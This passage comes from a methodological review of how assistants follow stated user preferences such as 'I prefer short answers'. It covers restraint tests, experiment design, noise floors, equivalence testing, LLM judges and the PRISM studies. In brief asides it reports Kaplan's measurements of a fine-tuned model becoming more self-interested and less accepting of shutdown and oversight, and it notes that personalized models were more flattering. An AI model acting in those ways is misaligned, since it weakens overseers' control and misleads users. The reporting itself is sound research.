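The default alone accounted for the containment in these cases, since adding a scope contained no more of them. The scope mattered for a third persona, a showy person who liked to draw attention, whose description could easily cover choices of style. For this persona, the default and scope together contained 9 of 13 cases, while the default alone contained none.

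A default works partly by replacing neutrality with another preference. In a related test, the instruction limited the trait to decisions about risk or money and gave the person "ordinary, understated preferences" for everything else. That suits people with ordinary tastes, but it would push someone with no preference toward the pewter phone case. Over ten turns of conversation, the instruction reduced the unwanted influence in all eight models tested, but kept it below the researchers' limit throughout in only three.

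In these experiments, the model is asked to imitate a described user, so the results don't directly show how an assistant treats its own user's preferences. But an assistant that knows its user likes risky investments could make the same mistake when it orders a phone case.

### When to set a preference aside

Sometimes a preference is on topic but still shouldn't decide the answer. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built *PairPref* to test this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user likes mouth-numbingly hot food and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

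In the selection test, the model chooses among four replies, which are the same in both situations:

- Order Sichuan hot pot with extra chilies.
- Order a lighter hot pot at medium heat, with a nod to the user's taste.
- Order a mild beef noodle soup, with no such nod.
- Check whether the restaurant is still delivering, which doesn't answer the question.

Neither of the middle two replies follows the preference, and only the first acknowledges it. Including both helps distinguish a model that mentions the preference from one that acts on it. A model passes a pair if it chooses the extra chilies for the solo diner and either of the middle replies for the shared bowl. In the free-answer test, the model writes its own replies and an LLM judge decides whether they use the preference and suit the situation. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

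| Model | Passed both situations, choosing a reply | Passed both situations, writing a reply | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured, single-origin coffee was at a market with just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly selected the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. That answer followed the preference but didn't solve the user's problem.

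The two tests' pass rates aren't directly comparable, as Lu and colleagues caution. The selection test accepts the medium-heat hot pot for the shared bowl, but the judge could count the same suggestion in a written reply as partly using the preference, which would fail the pair. The free-answer results also leave out replies that offered one option for each case, such as spicy if alone and mild if sharing, although a user might find those helpful.

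The selection scores have a different weakness, because much of the models' success came from matching replies to situations, which doesn't require knowing what the user likes. When five models took the test without seeing the stored preference, they still chose the preference-following reply 28 to 37 percentage points more often in the situation where it was appropriate than in the one where it wasn't. With the preference, the difference was 54 to 58 points.

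The written replies depended on the preference. When the researchers removed it, the average score for using it fell from 78–88 out of 100 to 11–16, even in situations that suited it. These models responded strongly to stored preferences, which was part of the problem. An instruction explaining that a preference can be true but not applicable helped GPT-6 Astra, which then used the preference in both replies 54 percent of the time and passed 26.8 percent of pairs. In the selection test, the same instruction made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference when they should have.

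### Evidence that a model honoured a preference

If a developer says that its assistant honours "I prefer short answers", the first test is whether the answers get longer when the user asks for long ones instead, by more than they vary between reruns of the same prompt. If they don't, passing the other tests means little, because an assistant that ignores the preference will also be unaffected by rewording it, show no side effects from it, and never apply it where it doesn't belong.

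Passing the reversal test isn't enough either, because an assistant might only be reacting to the word "short". A rewording test would reveal this if the assistant ignored "Keep it brief". The assistant might also shorten its answer when the user writes "My boss likes short answers, but I need the full explanation." A test of restraint would detect that mistake, and would also detect an assistant that gives a summary to a user who asked for a complete contract. Finally, the tester should check that the shorter answers are still correct and haven't become curt.

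The tests need to use the same model and the same preferences, since doing well on one can mean doing worse on another. None of the studies in this section runs all four tests. Zhou and Li combine reversal with rewording, and Lu and colleagues combine use with restraint. Okite and colleagues check whether the model follows the preference and measure one side effect, wrong answers.

How well an assistant has to do on each test depends on the preference. If the user has a nut allergy, ignoring it could be dangerous, while applying it too broadly might only rule out a few safe dishes. If the user wants short answers, ignoring that wastes a minute of their reading time, while applying it too broadly could leave out a warning they needed.

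## Designing a wording experiment for a model

One experiment can show whether a model follows "I prefer short answers" and how much the wording matters. The tester pairs each of several wordings of the statement with the same requests, adds a reversed version and some controls, and counts how often the answer is short. The tester should decide what to count and compare before seeing any results, because almost any results contain a pattern that looks meaningful afterwards.

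### What to count

Suppose an answer counts as short if it has 100 words or fewer. A program can apply this rule, but someone still has to decide whether headings, tables and code count toward the limit. Such details can matter a lot. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for picking out a model's final answers to maths problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23 to 57 percent on the same outputs.

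A cutoff keeps the arithmetic simple, but it treats an answer of 101 words the same as one of 400, so the tester should save the word counts too. The choice of outcome also affects how much the prompt appears to matter. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36 percent of the variation in how original the output was, but only 4 percent of the variation in how much the models produced.

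### Statements and requests

The four wordings to compare are "I prefer short answers", "Short answers suit me best", "I'd like your answers to be short" and "I like concise answers". Before the experiment, the tester should check that people would accept the same answers under all four. The experiment also needs a reversed statement, "I prefer long answers", because a model that ignores preferences would pass a test that only reworded the preference.

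One control prompt has no statement, to measure how often the model's answers are short anyway. The other has an irrelevant statement, such as "I prefer window seats", to test whether adding any personal remark changes the length. All the statements should go in the same place in the prompt.

The requests should come from questions that people really ask. The tester should exclude requests whose answers shouldn't change with a stated preference about length, such as a request for a 500-word essay or for the capital of Australia. The tester should write the rule for excluding them in advance, because dropping requests on the grounds that the model didn't respond to the preference would make the model look more responsive than it is.

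The experimenter then pairs every statement with every request and runs each combination several times. With 240 requests, seven conditions (the six statements and the prompt without one) and five runs per combination, the experiment takes 8,400 conversations.

### Running the conversations

Each run needs a fresh conversation with memory switched off, and the tester should check that each repeated call generates a new response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that at first 99.8 percent of repeated calls returned an exact copy of an earlier response, because the service handling the calls had stored it. A tester who didn't notice would have measured a noise floor of zero.

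Mixing the conditions in random order is also safer than finishing one before starting the next, since a vendor may update the model halfway through. The server can affect results too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested an unchanged model on different servers and got results up to about three percentage points apart.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so would remove most of the random variation, but it can also exaggerate or hide the effect of a rewording. Suppose a model can give either a short or a long answer to a request, and a rewording lowers the chance of the short one from 55 to 45 percent. At temperature zero the model always gives the likelier answer, so the tester would measure a drop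 of 100 points instead of ten. A drop from 95 to 60 percent would not show up at all, because the short answer would still be the likelier one.

### One model instead of many respondents

Unlike a respondent in a split-ballot survey, the model can answer every version of the same request without seeing the others. A question about tax law may get a long answer whatever the user prefers, but this affects every wording alike, so comparing the wordings on the same request removes its effect.

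Repeated runs of the same request, however, add less information than extra respondents in a survey would. Running one request 1,200 times would give a very precise result for that request, but one nearly useless for predicting any other. Running 240 requests five times each also gives 1,200 outputs, but they contain less information than outputs from 1,200 different requests would, because runs of the same request tend to agree.

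Ignoring that some test items are related makes the results look more precise than they are. On a reading test in which many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance.

Kaplan's remedy is to resample whole questions. In this experiment, the tester would draw 240 requests at random from the original 240, allowing repeats, and keep all of each request's runs. The tester would do this 10,000 times, recalculate the wording effect each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. This range shows how much the effect might change with other requests of the same kind, but not how another model would behave.

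### Reading the results

Suppose the experiment produces these invented results:

| Statement | Short answers |
|---|---|
| No statement | 30% |
| I prefer window seats. | 31% |
| I prefer short answers. | 84% |
| Short answers suit me best. | 82% |
| I'd like your answers to be short. | 85% |
| I like concise answers. | 61% |
| I prefer long answers. | 9% |

The four wordings average 78 percent, which is 48 points more than with no statement. The irrelevant statement makes almost no difference, so the gain comes from what the user asked for and not from adding a sentence. The reversal contrast is 78 − 9 = 69 points. The wording range, from best to worst, is 85 − 61 = 24 points.

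This model clearly responds to the preference, and its wording range is about a third of its reversal contrast. But the range tends to grow with the number of wordings, because each one is another chance of an extreme result, so ranges are only comparable between tests with the same number of wordings. The reversal contrast depends on a single reversed sentence. Reversing all four wordings would show whether the reverse of "I like concise answers" also gets a weaker response.

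Without the fourth wording, the range would be only three points. The model may be following that wording badly, or it may be right to treat "concise" differently, since a 130-word answer without padding is arguably concise but not short.

The saved word counts can help to separate these explanations. If the model sometimes overlooks the fourth wording and otherwise treats it like the other three, it must overlook it in about 42 percent of runs, because

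0.58 × 83.7 + 0.42 × 30 ≈ 61.

In that case, many of its answers should be as long as those it gives when no preference is stated. If most of the longer answers have between 100 and 150 words, the model has probably shortened them to fit its reading of "concise". The tester could then show people some of these answers and ask whether each one satisfies someone who wants short answers, and whether it satisfies someone who wants concise ones. If people accept them only as concise, the two wordings express different preferences and the model was right to treat them differently.

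A tester who finds one odd wording should report the results with and without it, because a single wording can dominate a study. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with five versions of the prompt. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Messing excluded it because it broke a rule that all versions must ask for the same answer format. Across the other four, differences in the prompt accounted for 2.7 percent of the uncertainty in the average score. The figure would have been 70 percent with the fifth version included and its cut-off responses marked wrong.

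### Separating the sources of variation

The average for each wording hides how the effect varies between requests. A simple statistical model separates the parts:

outcome = mean + request + wording + request-by-wording + residual.

The outcome is 1 if a run gives a short answer and 0 if it doesn't. The mean is the average over the four wordings, 0.78. The request term is how much more or less often a particular request gets a short answer, whatever the wording. The wording term is each wording's average minus the mean, and its four values here are +6, +4, +7 and −17 percentage points.

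The request-by-wording term is the part of a wording's effect that is specific to one request. Suppose a question about removing a wine stain gets a short answer 90 percent of the time, averaged over the wordings, so its request term is +12 points. Under "I like concise answers", the first three terms predict 78 + 12 − 17 = 73 percent. If the true rate is 50 percent, the request-by-wording term is −23 points. The residual is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

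Adding these terms works well for rates in the middle of the scale, but near either end the sum can go above 100% or below zero. For those rates, the tester can fit the same model to the log odds instead.

A tester who runs each prompt only once can't separate the last two terms. If the model gives a long answer to the wine question under one wording, the tester can't tell whether that wording works badly for that question or the run was a fluke. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive models are to prompt changes, used one run of each version and therefore treats its estimate of the prompt's influence as an upper limit. Anand used three runs to avoid this problem.

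The terms also show which part of the experiment to enlarge. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, with n requests, V wordings and m runs of each combination, the uncertainty in the overall average is

request variance/n + wording variance/V + request-by-wording variance/(nV) + residual variance/(nVm).

More requests reduce every part except the second, which only more wordings can reduce. In the example, the averages for the four wordings have a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If the tester uses the mean of those four averages to estimate the result for wordings in general, its standard error is about 11.4/√4 = 5.7 points, however many requests the tester adds. This calculation assumes that the four wordings are a random sample of what users might write. Sentences chosen by a researcher are not a random sample, and users' own messages would make a better one.

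### Subtracting the noise floor

To estimate the noise floor, the tester counts how often two runs of the same prompt disagree. If four of the five runs are short and one is long, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the estimate for that prompt is 40 percent. The experiment's noise floor is the average of these estimates over all the prompts.

To remove this noise from a comparison, let a and b be the shares of short answers under two wordings of one request, each based on m runs. The squared wording effect, with the noise removed, is

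(a − b)² − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(m − 1).

Suppose four of five answers are short under the first wording and two of five under the second. The squared difference is 0.16 and the noise correction is (0.16 + 0.24)/4 = 0.10, which leaves 0.06. If the second wording had produced three short answers, the squared difference would have been 0.04 and the result −0.06. The tester should keep negative values when averaging over requests, even though a real squared effect can't be negative, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upward.

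An average of 0.01 would mean that the two wordings typically differ by about ten points on a single request, since 0.1² = 0.01. This can happen even if their overall averages are the same.

Kaplan's null test checks the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. Each of 40 versions of two models answered the same questions twice, and Kaplan analysed the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On one group of questions, the 95 percent interval excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. In a wording experiment, the tester could compare two batches of runs that both use "I prefer short answers". If the analysis often finds a difference between them, it is underestimating the noise.

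### How many requests

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect the tester wants to detect. If p is the rate of short answers and d is the difference between two wordings, each wording needs about

16p(1 − p)/d²

independent runs. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d with a test at the 5 percent level, meaning one that reports a difference 5 percent of the time when there isn't one. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.10, the formula gives 16 × 0.25/0.01 = 400 runs for each wording.

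Repeated runs of a request aren't independent, so the tester has to multiply the result by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between them. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. Each wording then needs 1,200 runs, which is 240 requests with five runs each. If a request always got the same kind of answer, r would be 1 and the factor would be 5. The tester would need 400 requests again, and the repeats would have added nothing.

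This calculation gives each wording its own set of requests. Using the same requests for both wordings takes far fewer, and Miller gives a formula for this case:

n = 7.84 × (v + s₁/m + s₂/m)/d².

The number of requests is n, the variance of the wording effect across requests is v, and the run-to-run variances under the two wordings are s₁ and s₂. If p and r are both 0.5, as before, and the requests' rates under the two wordings correlate at 0.8, then v is 0.05 and s₁ and s₂ are each 0.125. With five runs, the tester needs about 80 requests instead of 240.

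If the tester ran each request only once per wording, they would need about 235 requests, but only 235 runs per wording instead of 400. So if requests are easy to find, using more of them takes fewer runs than repeating each one. Some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise floor, so a compromise is to run every request once or twice and a random subset many times.

### Testing whether two wordings are equivalent

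Suppose a small test with separate sets of requests produces 42 short answers out of 50 under one wording and 38 out of 50 under another. The difference is eight percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −8 to 24. Because the interval includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the interval also includes an effect of 20 points, so the test is too small to show that the wordings are equivalent.

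*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that with more than 11,000 pairs of trials, even an effect too small to matter would be statistically significant.

An equivalence test avoids both mistakes. Before collecting data, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin, one in each direction. The wordings count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that this is the same as checking whether a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval should be 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent chance of error.

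Choosing the margin requires judging how large a difference matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of five points in advance because the gap between its stronger and weaker groups of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of three and seven points. Five points would be defensible here too, since a result within that margin would mean that the wording changes the overall rate of short answers by at most one in twenty.

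"I prefer short answers" and "Short answers suit me best", two of the better wordings, differ by two points. With the same two correlations as before, this difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which gives a 90 percent interval from −0.5 to 4.5. The interval lies within the margin, so the test shows that the two wordings are equivalent on average.

"Short answers suit me best" and "I'd like your answers to be short" differ by three points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5. The interval extends beyond the margin, so the test doesn't show equivalence. In an ordinary test, the difference would be barely significant. But four wordings make six pairs, and comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this by adjusting all the pairwise comparisons together. After such a correction, the difference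 would no longer be significant, so this pair remains undecided.

A tester who sets the equivalence margin after seeing the data can almost always find one wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that it calculated its margins from its results. It therefore claims only to have ruled out effects larger than those margins, not to have shown equivalence.

The sample sizes in Singh's tables for equivalence tests are too low for the stated 80 percent power. The formula gives each of the two tests an 80 percent chance of success, but both have to succeed, and if the true difference is zero, that happens only about 60 percent of the time. Replacing the 0.84 in the formula with 1.28 corrects this and raises the required sample sizes by 39 percent. With the correction, the five-point test in the example needs about 185 requests, so 240 are enough. A margin of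 2.5 points would need about 740.

Two wordings can have the same average effect but different effects on individual requests. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems, and their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. But in 17.7 percent of comparisons one version was right and the other wrong, with each version being the correct one about half the time. Singh recommends reporting both figures. In a wording experiment, the noise floor is also worth reporting, because reruns of the same wording also produce changes that cancel out.

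### Using an LLM judge

A program can count words, but checking whether short answers are still correct, or have become curt, usually takes a person or an LLM judge. The judge shouldn't see the preference statement, because it might excuse a curt answer if it knows the user asked for brevity. Answers can also reveal the condition by opening with a phrase like "Here's a concise answer", so the tester should remove such phrases first. The judge should apply the same criterion in every condition.

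A judge can make mistakes without spoiling the comparison. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of curt answers and wrongly calls 20 percent of the others curt. If curtness really differs by 20 points between two wordings, the judge will report

(0.9 − 0.2) × 20 = 14 points.

These errors make the difference look smaller, but they can't create one where none exists. Kaplan argues similarly that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores both sides of a comparison. This holds only if the error rates are the same for both wordings. A judge that mistakes brevity for curtness will make more errors under the wording that produces shorter answers. The tester can check for this by having people score a sample of answers from each condition.

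Subasic and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions often changed individual verdicts, so the tester should score the same answers with several versions of the criterion. Using several judges may help even more. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the uncertainty in the average score, and the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than half a percent. Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16 percent of the variability to the judge, but measured it by having one judge score the same replies twice, so this figure leaves out any disagreement between judges.

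Adding requests doesn't correct a judge's bias. If one judge finds the answers to "I prefer short answers" curt and another doesn't, a tester who uses only the first judge will get the same biased result from 1,000 requests as from 100, only with a narrower interval. Anand shows that this kind of disagreement limits how reliable a single judge's scores can be.

Even a large panel of model judges can make the same mistakes, because models often learn from similar data. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* by Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong about 34 percent of the time on a set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

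### Published designs

Kaplan's study is the closest to this experiment. Kaplan tested whether fine-tuning had changed a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. The study used 30 questions each for self-interest and acceptance of oversight, with six paraphrases of every question, and 35 questions without paraphrases for compliance with harmful requests. On self-interest, the test could detect a change of about three points when the model gave the desired answer about 95 percent of the time, but only changes of 6.5 points or more when the answers varied more. Kaplan compared versions of a model and used the paraphrases to make the measurements more representative, whereas a wording experiment would compare the paraphrases themselves.

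Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, describe a test for a single recommendation, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. It has four tiers:

- T0 repeats the same prompt ten times.
- T1 changes the wording but not the decision, for example by swapping the options or asking which is worse.
- T2 narrows the question, for example to engineering students.
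- T3 broadens it or moves to a related case, such as high-school students.

A recommendation that changes in T0 or T1 gets the lowest rating, "No Warrant". A change in T2 or T3 shows how far the recommendation applies and isn't necessarily an error. GPT-5.6 Sol received "No Warrant" on 25 of 100 recommendations, and Llama 3.1 8B on 81.

The tiers are in a sensible order, because a tester should know how much a model varies by itself before attributing a change to the wording. For six of the seven models, adding T1 to T0 also improved predictions of how much people agreed about a decision. Asking a model how sure it is would be a poor substitute for these tests, since two models rated their confidence in a recommendation about selling concert tickets at 100 percent, yet failed both T0 and T1.

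But the pass rule is too strict for measuring a wording effect, because one change among many runs is enough to fail. For most of the models, the reruns used a temperature of 1, while each rewording ran once at temperature 0, so you can't subtract the noise in T0 from the changes in T1. Vardi and Sedoc studied the model's own recommendations, but their tiers could be adapted to a user's preference. For example, T2 could use "I prefer short answers to work questions".

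Their T1 is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they can't say what the correct output is. Instead of checking one output, they change the input and check whether the outputs have the expected relation to each other. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies that connect the method with language models. In *Test It Before You Trust It* by Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), the relation has the form

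g(P(x)) = P(f(x)).

The model is P, the original input is x, f is the change to the input, and g is the change that should follow in the output. For a rewording, g leaves the output unchanged, and for a reversal it turns the output into its opposite, so one formula can describe both the invariance test and the reversal test.

Writing a correct relation takes care. To test negation, Racharak and colleagues changed "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to ask whether it would be "not uncommon". Under their relation, the answer should reverse, but the two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a model that correctly answers no to both would fail.

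The usual score in metamorphic testing is the pass rate, the share of tests in which the relation holds, and it can mislead when outputs vary at random. If a model has an 84 percent chance of giving a short answer to any request under either of two wordings, one run of each wording will match only 73 percent of the time. That pass rate would look like a serious fault even though the wording has no effect. The tester should compare the pass rate with the match rate for two runs of the same wording.

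Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024) included such a baseline in *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*. They gave GPT-3.5, now long out of date, a user's film ratings and asked for five recommendations. Then they doubled all the ratings, so that 2/5 became 4/10. The lists had a rank correlation of 0.91 when the prompt stayed the same, where 1 means the same order, and 0.48 when the ratings were doubled. Most of the recommended films were still the same. The new prompt also changed the meaning slightly, because it still gave 1 as the lowest rating, so a film that had the lowest score, 1/5, was now one point above the lowest, at 2/10.

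QSTN, survey software by Kreutner and colleagues, automates much of this work. It can paraphrase a question, replace words with synonyms, add typos or reverse the answer options without changing the rest of the prompt. It can also present each question in a new conversation, present them one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one prompt. A wording experiment needs a new conversation for each question, because otherwise the model could see one version while answering another.

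In one of Kreutner and colleagues' tests, putting all the questions in one prompt took about an hour and a half, compared with almost three and a half hours for separate conversations, but it also changed how closely the model's answers matched those of real people. QSTN is built for questionnaires with fixed answers, so a tester studying open-ended answers would still have to add the word count and the noise correction.

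### What to report

Readers need the exact text of every statement, its place in the prompt, the scoring rule, the model version, the dates and the temperature. They also need to know whether the model reasoned before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it became more self-interested than a copy trained only on good advice. The difference was 30 points with reasoning off but only about one point with reasoning on, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Wording effects might also depend on this setting.

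A paper should report the number of requests and the number of runs per request separately, because "1,200 answers" could mean 1,200 requests run once each or one request run 1,200 times. Many papers leave out such details. Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical margin for equivalence set in advance.

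The tester should report the rate for every condition, with an interval that accounts for repeated runs, as well as the noise floor and the number of requests on which the wordings differed. If the tester also publishes the model's answers, readers who would set the limit for a short answer at 60 words can redo the analysis using that limit without running the model again.

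## Whether the statement captures what the person wants

Rewording and reversal tests check only how a person's stated preference affects the model's output, not whether the statement matches what the person wants. If a user writes "I prefer short answers" but is happier with long ones, a model that passes all of those tests will keep giving that user answers that are too short.

This puts a limit on what following the statement can achieve. Suppose each user wants either short or long answers, the statement matches what they want with probability c, and the model does what the statement says with probability f. If the two are independent, the answer suits the user with probability

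cf + (1 − c)(1 − f).

The second term covers cases in which the model's mistake cancels the user's. If c is 0.7, raising f from 0.8 to 1 increases the share of suitable answers from 62 to 70 percent. To exceed 70 percent, the model would need other evidence of what the user wants.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assume that people have preferences about a model's responses and that the rating task records them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that either assumption can fail.

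Some recorded preferences are non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative. In a 1964 study by Philip Converse, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on several issues. Other preferences are constructed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, for example when someone rates a response without reading it properly. A genuine preference should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and should predict what the person chooses.

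Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots in 2023 and rated their responses. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

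These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings and classified them by their own judgment. PRISM participants also rated up to four responses side by side, so a participant could have rated the same greeting 100 next to bad replies and 10 next to better ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined wording, using a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. On a pair about reverse-engineering software, 22 percent differed by that much, although the average ratings were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. The wording may have raised some people's ratings and lowered others', or people may have been inconsistent. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so there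 is no measure of how much ratings would vary without a change in wording.

In a small supplementary survey, 15 people rated two pairs of equivalent prompts, one of which was the same pair about reverse-engineering software. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, but it was statistically significant for only one pair. With only two pairs and 15 people, the survey can't show how often rewording matters or how many people are sensitive to it. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Their spread implies a shift of at least about 25 points on one pair, yet only about 13 percent of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. For both figures to be right, those two people must have changed their ratings by nearly the whole scale while almost everyone else moved by just under 15 points in the same direction.

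The argument concerns ratings, but preference statements can have the same faults. If a setup form makes everyone choose a level of formality, people who have never thought about it will choose one, and the assistant may apply that choice to every conversation. Asking again later in different words would reveal some of these non-attitudes. But it wouldn't reveal that one user means "informative" by "helpful" and another means "emotionally supportive", because each could answer consistently.

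### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people said they valued with what they rewarded. The 1,396 participants in the analysis had first used sliders to rate the importance of traits such as factual, creative and safe. They had then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. For each of seven traits, the analysis allowed the effect of the trait on a person's ratings to depend on how important that person had said it was:

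effect on rating = β + γ × stated importance.

Here β is the effect for someone who gives the trait average stated importance. γ is positive if people who call a trait important also reward it more, and zero if people's stated priorities are unrelated to their ratings.

The result depended on how the researchers measured the traits. They first used text proxies, features a program can compute. The proxy for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalized words, and the proxy for "safe" counted cautious phrases. With these proxies, the average γ across the seven traits was 0.09 rating points (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.25), so stated priorities barely matched the ratings.

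The researchers then replaced each proxy with other participants' perceptions of the model that had written the response. The average γ rose to 0.93. A weighted mix of text features, chosen to predict people's perceptions, gave 0.42, though the data didn't clearly show that it differed from either of the other measures.

A gap between stated and revealed preferences can therefore come from how the preference is measured. Factuality was measured by counting numbers and capital letters, but someone who values facts has no particular reason to reward capital letters, and the count had almost no relationship with how factual people found a response. With a proxy like that, γ would be close to zero even if everyone knew exactly what they wanted and rated responses accordingly.

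The perception measure also has weaknesses. It describes a model's general reputation rather than the particular response, and models with a good reputation for one trait tended to have one for all seven. General quality doesn't explain the whole result, because pairing each priority with the wrong trait reduced the average γ to −0.06. But averaging many people's perceptions also removes noise, which may account for part of the advantage over the proxies. The effect was small even with this measure. When stated importance and the trait's reputation were both one standard deviation higher, the rating rose by an extra 0.93 points on a 100-point scale, while a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher.

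The sliders didn't mention length, but some participants did in their written feedback. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would be roughly indifferent to length. When Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, the estimate implied that such a person would still reward length by about two points. Both figures are extrapolations, because few people asked that often. The program that searched for requests also found only about a fifth of them.

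Rewarding length doesn't necessarily contradict a request for brevity. The median response was only 57 words long, and someone who wants short answers could reasonably prefer 80 words to 30.

The order of the sliders is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Each participant saw the traits in a random order. A trait's position shifted its average stated importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100, and the overall effect was not significant. Participants rated each trait separately, so order could still matter when someone lists several preferences in one sentence.

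### Personalized models and the people they were for

Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to try models personalized for them. In the experiment, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model
- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' ratings
- a version fine-tuned on those ratings that also learned a separate representation of each person
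- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt

After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8 percent of the time, the model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5 percent, the generic model 22.0 percent and the model prompted with a description of the user 17.7 percent. Adding the description therefore seemed to make the model less appealing to that user.

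That result combines two kinds of description. Some participants' prompts contained only demographic facts, such as age and gender. Others also contained a GPT-4o summary of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. Adding the summaries had no clear advantage. The odds of a participant choosing the prompted model were 1.07 times as high with demographics alone as with a summary added, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.36. A footnote gives average ratings of 59 for the summaries and 52 for the demographic prompts, but the difference in the regression tables is about one point.

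The prompted models' first responses were also shorter, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the generic model. Each extra 100 characters raised a response's odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found no significant penalty for prompting in people's choices or rankings.

The models did about as badly when the prompt contained no stated preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that following stated preferences made them worse. The models were also small and are now old, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading ones.

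### When words and choices disagree

Suppose a user has asked for short answers but keeps rating long ones higher. One view is that the assistant should keep its answers short, because the user can read the request, see that it explains the short answers, and change it. If the assistant quietly switched to long answers, the user would have no written request to correct.

PRISM-X participants rated six sources of information for personalization on usefulness, comfort and their sense of control. Stated preferences scored highest, at 76 out of 100, just ahead of ratings of responses at 73. Chat history scored 64, and physical reactions such as eye movements scored 36. People's stated preferences also seem to last. When shown the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92 percent of participants agreed that the text still represented them. But people may be inclined to endorse their own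 words, and 47 percent changed something when invited to edit the text.

A statement can also express what someone wants on reflection. The fine-tuned models in PRISM-X were more flattering and quicker to agree, and participants rated conversations higher when models behaved this way. A user who writes "Don't flatter me" may know that flattery works on them and want the assistant to avoid it for that reason.

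The other view is that the assistant should learn from behaviour, because people can't list everything that matters to them. The PRISM sliders didn't let people mention length, yet length was strongly associated with ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their individually tuned model learned preferences that people can't put into words, since it still did better than the generic model after they adjusted for length. But most of its advantage came from training on everyone's ratings, and tuning to the individual added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

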